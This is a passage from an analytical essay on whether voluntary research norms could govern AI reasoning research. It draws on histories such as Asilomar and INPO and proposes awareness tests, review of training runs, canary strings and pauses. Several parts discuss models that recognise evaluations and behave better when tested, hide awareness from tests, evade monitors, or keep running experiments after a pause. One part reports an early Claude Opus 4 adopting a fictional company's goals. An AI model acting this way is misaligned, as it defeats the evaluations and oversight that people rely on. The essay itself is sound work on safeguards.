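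| Readable reasoning, 2025 | Partly; no minimum level | A few frontier labs | Low at first, then rising | None at first, later EU reporting | None | Disputed | Labs report, but readability has fallen |
| Frontier lab pauses, 2026 | Partly | A few frontier labs | High, but for short periods | Voluntary commitments | Each company's own | No joint pause to break | Brief pauses; record scores continued |

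Having few research groups was not enough for a norm to hold. American cryptographers were a small community, but they distrusted their reviewer, whereas the influenza researchers were calling for a pause in their own work.

Setting a condition for ending a pause seems to have affected how the pause ended more than whether researchers kept to it. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 were waiting for a meeting, where they reached an agreement, while the influenza researchers had only set a number of days for their pause.

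Eleven cases are too few for statistical analysis, particularly when so many of their features vary together. They are also here because they are well known, so the list may miss proposed pauses that nobody joined and norms that people follow so completely that they never make the news. The cases are not independent either, since the influenza researchers and the mirror-life scientists knew what had happened at Asilomar. A hazard also looks easier to define in hindsight, once a norm against it has held.

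### When one group can act for everyone

A norm can fail even if everybody in the field means well. Suppose 20 groups could each publish a dangerous method, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. With 40 groups it is 87%. For *N* groups that each go wrong with probability *p*, the chance is

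1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

When any group can act alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most, even if the average bid was about right. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one to do it, a landowner named Thomas Austin who thought a few "could do little harm".

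In this model, nobody profits from going ahead. Real groups may go ahead for money or credit as well as by honest mistake.

The number of groups that could break a norm can also grow. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make scientific ideas almost free while physical tests stay expensive. If so, AI will probably add more such groups in fields where computers can do the testing, such as AI research, than in virology.

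The 64% figure holds only if the groups' mistakes are independent, but researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences often make the same mistakes. If all 20 groups always reached the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken publication would be only 5%. For a case in between, suppose the shared evidence is misleading one time in ten. Each group then has a 41% chance of wrongly publishing, compared with 1% the rest of the time. Each group's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one wrongly publishes is about 26%.

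Shared mistakes are harder to correct, though. If 20 groups with independent 5% error rates took a majority vote, they would wrongly approve publication less than once in a billion votes, but if they all made the same mistake, the vote would repeat it. A field whose members share a mistake needs outsiders more than a vote, as synthetic biologists found when they asked ecologists and immunologists about mirror cells.

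Excessive caution does serious damage when any group can block the rest, but little when any group can act, because somebody else will probably do the useful work. If 20 reviewers each hold a veto and have an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing a worthwhile project, at least one of them will block it 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where one permanent member can stop a resolution that the other four support. A pause that needs everyone's consent has the same weakness. In 1939 Joliot's refusal was enough to end the secrecy pact for all the physicists who had accepted it.

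Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for a group to correct for the unilateralist's curse. It can share its evidence with the other groups, though that may be impossible when the evidence is what it fears publishing. It can defer to a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. It can also require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of their model, if only one group can act, it should do so whenever it estimates that the benefit is above zero. If two groups can act, each should wait until its estimate reaches 0.54 times the typical error, and if four can, until it equals the typical error.

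A vote limited to groups able to do the work may favour going ahead, because people who thought the work a bad idea may never have learned to do it. Kate Adamala, who gave up trying to build a mirror cell, would eventually lose her vote, leaving the decision to those who carried on. Such a vote would also exclude the people the work could harm.

The main objection to deferring to the majority comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances began with someone defying the majority, and that their principle might not have improved the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues' own answer to the objection is that people may remember the successes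 better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged dissent so heavily that some extra boldness helped. Modern science gives prizes for being first, so it probably needs that extra boldness less. The objection is also weaker for releases of organisms or methods that nobody can take back than for theories, since a mistaken theory does limited harm before others refute it.

### Rules for sharing a fishery

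The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Many economists had assumed that such people would overuse the resource unless a government or private owner took control. Ostrom found many communities that had managed perfectly well for generations. No single rule worked everywhere, but the arrangements that lasted tended to meet these conditions:

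- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's costs are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors check both the users and the resource, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start low and rise for people who keep breaking the rules.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
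- The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, local rules fit within wider ones.

Michael Cox and colleagues later examined more than 100 studies that tested these conditions, and about two thirds supported them. Ostrom and her colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people could invest tokens in a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. The group would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total. In theory, selfish players would invest 64, and players who could not talk to each other invested even more. Talking face to face helped a great deal, although nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the possible maximum after paying the fines.

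Recombinant DNA research under the NIH met several of Ostrom's conditions. Scientists helped write the rules, each university had its own committee, anyone could propose changes, and the government backed the system, though monitoring was its weak point. The norm against creating gene-edited babies had almost none of these supports. Nobody knew which laboratories and clinics belonged to the community, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

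Ostrom's conditions are a better guide to small, repeated breaches, such as careless impact statements, than to a pause that a single defector can ruin. Penalties that start low make sense when a community can survive the first offence. A fisherman who cheats takes some extra fish, and his neighbours can warn him and fine him the next time, but a laboratory that publishes a dangerous method may do serious harm the first time.

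Fishermen also suffer directly when the fish run out. Researchers and companies may worry mostly about their reputations, which they can protect without removing the danger.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the United States, the share of people who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association there responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

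*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry association's ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the codes.

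To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. They then measured how quickly companies inside and outside the programme improved.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little power to detect an effect. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. Emissions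 across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a trade association looking only at its own members could easily have credited its programme with the decline.

Companies chose whether to join the association, and those with the hardest pollution problems may have had the most reason to do so. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They studied 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001 and predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They too found that members' plants did not cut pollution relative to similar plants owned by non-members.

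The US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling cites a more favourable analysis of Responsible Care, according to which executives from leading companies pressed their less diligent counterparts at industry meetings. They may well have done so, but the emissions data suggest that the pressure was too weak. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the trade association responded to its critics by pointing to changes it had made since, including a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Neither study tests Responsible Care with outside checks in place.

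### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities built a much stricter system. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the oil spill commission's 2011 report, about 20 inspectors visited each site every two years, some permanent staff and others borrowed from rival utilities. An inspection took five or six weeks in all, and INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5.

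Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down. The utilities' shared insurer could also see the grades and charged badly run plants more.

INPO's private pressure worked at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, only after an agency with legal power joined in. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

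In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees considers its self-regulation a surprising success. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, and the commission thought INPO had helped. It is uncertain how much, because regulation, equipment and management also changed. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO executive Jeff Place gives the utilities most of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

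People also disagree about where INPO's power comes from. King and Lenox stress the NRC, which can punish a utility that ignores its peers. The commentator Jack Devanney stresses insurance. Under US law, all nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, and a plant outside INPO would be almost impossible to insure. On either account, utilities had much stronger reasons than embarrassment to follow INPO.

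INPO had other advantages that most research fields lack. It dealt with a few companies at fixed sites, and regulation limited competition between them. Safety also saved the companies money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

In April 2026 Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many of these companies have not built a reactor, so they have not yet seen the savings. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to reduce its own inspections, partly because it considered the industry's safety culture strong. If utilities listen to INPO because the regulator is credible, fewer inspections could weaken the culture the NRC is relying on.

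### Were the norms cheap, enforced or unnecessary?

Some norms held in large part because researchers had to give up little to follow them. Mirror-life researchers could keep their careers, and the biologists of 1974 lost only months. The norm on readable reasoning is the best test of this explanation because the companies and the request stayed the same while the companies came to have more to give up. OpenAI compromised once a less readable design offered an advantage, though that is a single example.

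Some people made real sacrifices for these norms, including the pioneers of recombinant DNA who signed the 1974 letter and the young physicists who held back papers in 1940. Making a norm easy to follow does not guarantee results either. The cryptographers' review and the NeurIPS impact statements were easy to follow because they required so little.

The case for enforcement rests mainly on the contrast between INPO and Responsible Care, but voluntary oversight has also failed in finance. In 2004 the US financial regulator let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that without a binding veto, institutions that refuse military AI work lose out to those that accept it. In the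 paper's simple model, voluntary restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the default numbers, while restraint under a veto equals whatever level the veto enforces. The model therefore assumes that enforcement works, and real enforcement often doesn't. He Jiankui ignored his government's guidelines, and the American review of dangerous virus research covered only four projects in about seven years.

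The fission review and the recombinant DNA pause also held before any law required them. Enforcement seems to matter more as time passes and money becomes involved. The best-known breach of the recombinant DNA rules came after the voluntary pause, during the race to clone the insulin gene. The threat of losing NIH grants did not prevent the breach, but it gave the researchers much of their reason to destroy their bacteria and start again.

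Some norms may appear successful because the hazard was never very large. If a biologist had secretly broken the 1974 pause, probably nobody would have fallen ill and nobody would have found out. The absence of known breaches is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it would be if the organisms had been dangerous. Similarly, Germany was not close to building a bomb, so the physicists' secrecy could not have been what stopped it.

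The recombinant DNA pause ended so well partly because scientists had overestimated the hazard, and the rules became easier to obey as the NIH relaxed them. The overestimate doesn't explain why scientists complied before then, since they did not yet know they had made it. Influenza researchers never got similar reassurance about their own work, and their dispute outlasted their pause by more than a decade. If a hazard turns out to be real, the rules have to stay strict or become stricter while the work becomes easier and more profitable, and none of the voluntary norms in the table has yet held for long under those conditions.

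## What norms for reasoning research could look like

Reasoning researchers could adopt two fairly easy norms now: measuring how each new method changes a model's awareness, and keeping their test questions out of training data. Outside review of large training runs would cover the models that matter most, but only if the frontier labs accepted a reviewer who could block a run. A pause isn't feasible yet because nobody has agreed on what should trigger it or who could make every developer stop.

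### The Mirror Test and the parity principle

Sahoo and colleagues propose the Mirror Test, a standard set of tasks that researchers would give a model before and after any change meant to improve its reasoning. They named it after a 1970 experiment in which Gordon Gallup studied whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror. They also propose a Reasoning Safety Parity Principle, under which nobody should publish an improvement in reasoning without measuring how the method changes situational awareness. They compare this to clinical trials, which report a drug's side effects along with its benefits.

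The Mirror Test has tasks for each of the paper's five levels of awareness. A high score on any of these tasks could also have an explanation other than awareness.

| Level | Example of a task | What counts as awareness | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Reply to a friend's invitation to coffee | The reply acknowledges being an AI | Developers train assistants to say so |
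| Context recognition | Answer the same question after a casual introduction and after an academic one | The answers differ | The introduction may call for a different style |
| Training awareness | Predict how a system trained on people's ratings differs from one trained on automatic scores | Better predictions about the system that resembles the model | People have written more about that kind of system |
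| Strategic awareness | Choose between a truthful answer and one that looks helpful to an evaluator | The model favours the evaluator's approval | The model flatters everybody |
| Self-modelling | Predict its own behaviour in a new situation | The prediction is accurate | The model behaves very predictably |

Sahoo and colleagues offer this as a design and do not say how many questions the test needs, how to combine the levels, how large a rise would be worrying or who should run it. They also want tasks that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary conversation, which is hard to achieve with a standard test. Results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same questions, but widely used questions soon appear in articles, code and the next model's training data.

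They are too pessimistic in worrying that every test teaches a model what to hide. A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so it can learn from a test only if someone later trains it, or its successor, on the transcripts or on text about them. Researchers can therefore prevent much of the problem by controlling where that material goes.

The parity principle has larger gaps. It does not define an improvement in reasoning or specify a test, and it requires no action whatever the result. Researchers who found an alarming rise in self-awareness could report it and publish anyway. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine whose side effects are too severe, but no one has that authority over training methods.

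### A worked example

Suppose a university group has a training method that makes an open model with 14 billion weights better at mathematics. The original model gets 60% on an awareness test. The group wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each version of the model answers its own independent sample of questions, the number each needs is

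*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The two scores are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Each *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary from question to question. The result is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 questions for each version.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula and several ways to reduce the number of questions needed. The easiest is to give both versions the same questions and compare their scores question by question, since some questions will be easier than others for both. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 730 questions are enough. Asking each question repeatedly also helps. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts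 the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Related questions have the opposite effect. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the uncertainty in a model's score was three times the usual estimate. If the questions on an awareness test were as closely related, the group would need about nine times as many.

The most convenient test is the multiple-choice part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. Inspect Evals' *SAD*, a guide to running it, lists 2,904 questions in five tasks. The largest task uses 1,200 questions to test whether a model knows how it differs from a human. Another 400 questions test whether it can tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

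Pooling all the questions into one score would be misleading. If the model improved by 12 points on knowing that it is not human and did not improve on anything else, the pooled score would rise by 5 points, though nothing worrying had happened. If it instead improved by 10 points on recognising tests, the pooled score would rise by only 1.4 points, and the group would probably miss the change.

The group should therefore report each task separately and decide in advance which one matters. But with only 400 questions about recognising tests, it could reliably detect only rises of about 10 points or more, or 7 if it compared the two versions question by question. The questions are also hard. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, scored 51.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

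Accuracy also depends on wording. When Nayan and colleagues reworded these 400 questions neutrally, it fell by 5.1 points on average, though some models improved. That drop is as large as the effect the group is looking for. The group should use several wordings of each question and treat them as one question when it calculates the uncertainty, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. The same paper compares a model with itself to see how much scores vary by chance. The group also needs a third version of its model, trained for equally long on something other than reasoning. Otherwise it cannot tell whether better reasoning raised the score or any further training would have.

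### What rise would matter, and what should follow

A detectable rise may be too small to matter. Nobody has yet connected a given score on an awareness test to a given amount of harm, so the group has to decide how large a rise matters before it sees the results. Suppose it decides to ignore any rise below 3 points. If both versions then get the same score on 1,470 questions each, the usual 95% margin of error is still about 3.5 points either way, so the group could not rule out a rise that it had called important.

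Instruction tuning is a rough baseline for judging how much a method improves a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, because nearly every public assistant has been through it. If a method for improving mathematical reasoning had a much smaller effect than instruction tuning does, it would be hard to call that effect alarming.

If the group does find a significant rise, it should first repeat the test with new questions, because about 10 in every 400 papers would show a significant rise by chance even if no method had any effect. Next it should check whether the model's behaviour has changed, for example by making the same harmful requests with and without signs that it is being tested. If the model refuses about equally often either way, the group can publish the method with the measurement. If the model behaves better only when it sees signs of a test, the group should also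 warn anyone who evaluates it, and developers should repeat the comparison before using the method on a larger model.

The group should not simply train the model until its awareness score falls, because the model might learn to score lower without becoming less aware. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a better approach. When the company's monitoring reveals a problem, staff build a separate test to guide their work on a fix and take the training data from a third source. They keep the original monitoring out of training so that it can still show whether the fix worked.

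### An impact evaluation with every paper

If this norm covered every general gain in reasoning, it would cover nearly the whole field, since researchers routinely judge new training methods by maths and logic scores. Researchers would probably come to treat such a broad rule as a formality, much as they did the NeurIPS impact statements. A narrower rule could apply only to papers that report changing a model's weights, claim better reasoning in several subjects, and release the model or the training recipe. It would exclude papers on prompting methods or on tools for a single subject.

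Conference chairs would have to choose the test and the minimum number of questions. Authors who chose for themselves could pick a test their model had already mastered, or ask too few questions to detect anything. This would be more common than openly refusing to run the test, because running it is cheap. All 2,904 multiple-choice questions total about 550,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and even a reasoning model that wrote 1,000 tokens per answer would produce only about 3 million. Designing the comparison and training the third version of the model would cost more.

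Reviewers could rerun the test if the model's weights were released, but for a closed model they would have to trust the company. Purely voluntary reporting would probably be patchy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models. Nearly all had a description, but only three quarters of the descriptions had sections on safety. The amount of safety information depended on who had made the model, not on how many people used it.

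A model might also recognise the awareness test and hide what it knows. This seems unlikely in the open models that university groups use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, at most 0.2% of answers from six such models showed signs of adapting to a test strategically, though a model could adapt without any sign of it in its written answer. Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal activity. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions so heavily that one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, a classifier using that activity could still distinguish tests from ordinary use almost perfectly.

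Impact evaluations are less trustworthy for frontier models, which matter most, because concealment is a more serious possibility in them. Evaluations of less advanced models are still useful as an early warning about methods that a frontier lab might adopt.

### Review before large training runs

A review could apply only to training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Chae and colleagues note that EU and Californian law already use such thresholds, of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ calculations respectively, to determine who must disclose safety risks. The university group would be far below both. By a common estimate, training takes six calculations per weight for each token, so training the group's model on 10 billion tokens would take roughly 10²¹ calculations, or a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

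This would spare universities and let reviewers concentrate on a few companies. But a company can use a method that a university developed cheaply in an enormous run. Reviewers should therefore ask for small-scale impact evaluations of each new method before the run begins, and the universities' measurements would be useful for these.

Frontier labs currently review their own methods and runs. An outside reviewer would need the power to refuse a run, which would delay a company by weeks and reduce its lead over rivals. The developers most likely to avoid review are those in countries that don't require it and those that split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold. Evaluators could catch this splitting if they could see how a company uses its computers.

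Reviewers would also miss some problems. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. It fixed many but acknowledges that it did not catch all of them in time. Reviewers should therefore require awareness tests at several points during a training run and agree in advance on what result would stop the run.

Safety researchers also need models that reason better. A model that monitors other models for deception has to follow complicated arguments, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that such a monitor might itself become aware. A reviewer could approve a method for a monitor used only inside the company and refuse it for a public agent, but a rule about publication could not make that distinction. This exception for monitors would be easy to abuse, because nearly any reasoning research can be described as useful for safety. Applicants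 should have to name the monitor, say what it currently misses, and explain why an existing model would not be good enough.

### Withholding methods

Researchers could also agree not to publish training recipes that sharply increase a model's self-awareness. The authors would decide what to withhold, perhaps with advice from a conference. This would mainly hurt students who need papers, and the agreement would fail if any other group found the same recipe and published it. Outsiders can see who has published a method, but usually not who is using it.

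The strongest reason against this option is that it would help closed labs, which can use a method without publishing it. If universities withdrew from the work, it would continue where fewer outsiders could examine it. Secrecy is also poorly suited to a hazard that would come with the improved model itself, whoever trained it.

Advocates of openness can cite Nayan and colleagues, who could examine models' internal activity only because the developers had released the weights. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could use their findings to help a model cheat on safety tests. They published overall statistics but no tools for attacking models, which is a sensible compromise because evaluators need the measurements more than the tools. Releasing the weights of a dangerous model is harder to defend.

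Another view is that society should prepare for models that recognise tests, rather than try to prevent such models. Sahoo and colleagues support part of this approach, recommending a combination of several kinds of monitoring, such as mathematical checks on behaviour, statistical detectors for unusual activity and human panels, so that if a model evades one, another may catch it.

However, they also say that awareness is easier to prevent than to detect afterwards. By their own argument, the only sure way to prevent it is to stop improving reasoning, and they reject that option. Building safeguards that work even on an aware model fits the rest of their argument better.

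### Keeping test questions out of training data

Withholding test material makes more sense, because a test loses value once models have trained on it. Test authors can mark their files with a canary string, a long, unique code. Developers can then remove every document containing the code from their training data. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, the creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, introduced the practice in 2022.

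The training data for Claude Opus 4 included about 150,000 public transcripts without such markers, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. They came from an experiment in which researchers told a model that its developer was working with Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company. The transcripts didn't include the instructions that set up this fiction. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if the story were true, and once listed promoting Jones Foods' interests among its goals. Further training removed most of this behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. It began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes.

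Published research might also make models less aligned if they are trained on it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that discussion of misaligned AI in training data can have this effect. Adding invented stories about AIs that behave well made models more aligned, even when the other text was left in. Marking safety papers is therefore only one way to reduce the effect.

The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if developers look for them. The LessWrong post reports that Google searches for the test questions instead. A commenter with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models replied that this is stricter, because it also catches copies that have no canary string. The post's author thinks it misses other material that canary strings would have caught. A developer could easily search for both.

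Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both recite BIG-bench's canary string. This shows that the string was in their training data, but not that the test questions were, because people also quote the string when they write about it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 Pro often treated real situations as tests, though nobody has shown that leaked tests caused this.

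Even a developer that filters carefully will miss some copies. Anthropic reports that it removed marked documents, exact matches and close matches from Claude Opus 4.5's training data, but that reworded problems from a mathematics competition remained. On one of them, the model reached 27,903 + 32,768 and then answered 237. That is the correct answer to the problem but not the sum of those numbers, so the model had probably memorised it.

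Marking a file takes minutes, so researchers lose almost nothing by doing it. The people most likely to undermine the norm are developers who ignore the markers and readers who repost questions without them. Test authors can also keep some questions private, as the Situational Awareness Dataset does with 64 of its questions.

A newer method keeps the whole test secret, even from the company whose model is being tested. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a trial by Google and several partners, including Singapore's AI safety institute. They ran a Gemini model on the test in a secure computing environment that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. This protects the test much better than a canary string does, but it needs the company's cooperation, and other researchers cannot judge whether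 the questions are good.

### A pause with a stated trigger

A pause could cover reinforcement learning for general reasoning on the largest models, while work on small models, testing and safety continued. The field would state the trigger in advance. For example, developers might agree to stop if outside evaluators found that two companies' models misbehaved at least twice as often in disguised tests as in obvious ones, and that the gap had grown during reasoning training. They would resume when the gap closed or when evaluators could measure behaviour reliably despite the gap. The influenza researchers' pause had no such condition for restarting.

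A trigger for a pause is easier to agree on before anyone knows which company will have to stop. But it gives companies a reason to avoid looking for the problem or to train away its visible signs. Outside evaluators would therefore have to choose the tests and announce the results. They would also need to see how each company uses its computers, as they would for a review of large training runs.

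Developers would give up far more under a pause in training than under the other options, and any developer that kept training could overtake the rest. Many people therefore think only a law can work, and for a long pause they are probably right, given how little the voluntary pauses of 2026 slowed frontier development. But a law would not bind developers in other countries, and it would also need the definition of covered work and the measurements that the field now lacks. The NIH could quickly turn the recombinant DNA agreement into rules because scientists had already sorted the experiments by risk.

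A pause would also have to cover AI agents, which now do part of the research and could keep running experiments after human researchers agreed to stop. It would therefore have to apply to computing jobs, whether a person or an agent starts them.

AI companies can also restrict what their models help with. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic limited how well Fable 5 could help people build frontier language models, without showing users when the limits applied. Similar limits could help enforce a pause, but makers of open-weight models could not impose them on people who run and retrain the models privately. Hidden limits could also spoil a safety researcher's experiment without the researcher knowing.

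### What each option would need

| Option | Conditions for it to work | In place in December 2026 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact evaluation with each paper | A narrow definition, a suitable test and a conference that insists on it | Cheap tests and sound statistical methods | Enough questions about recognising tests, an agreed margin and a rule at any of the three largest conferences |
| Review before large runs | A threshold, access for outsiders and a reviewer who can refuse | Legal thresholds for disclosure, the labs' own reviews and some outside access | An independent power to refuse |
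| Withholding methods | Few groups able to find the method, and labs that also refrain from using it | Neither | Both |
| Protecting test material | Authors who mark or hide their tests, and developers who filter them out | Canary strings, filtering by some developers and one double-blind trial | Filtering by all developers, and routine secret testing |
| Pause with a trigger | An agreed trigger and restart test, outside checks and participation by every leading developer | Labs that can stop their own training quickly | Nearly everything else |

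The organisers of the next reasoning workshop could supply much of what the first option lacks. They could name a test, set a minimum number of questions and ask that every paper releasing a model report results from before and after training. They could also ask authors to put a canary string in any test material they publish. Neither request would need the consent of a frontier lab or a government.
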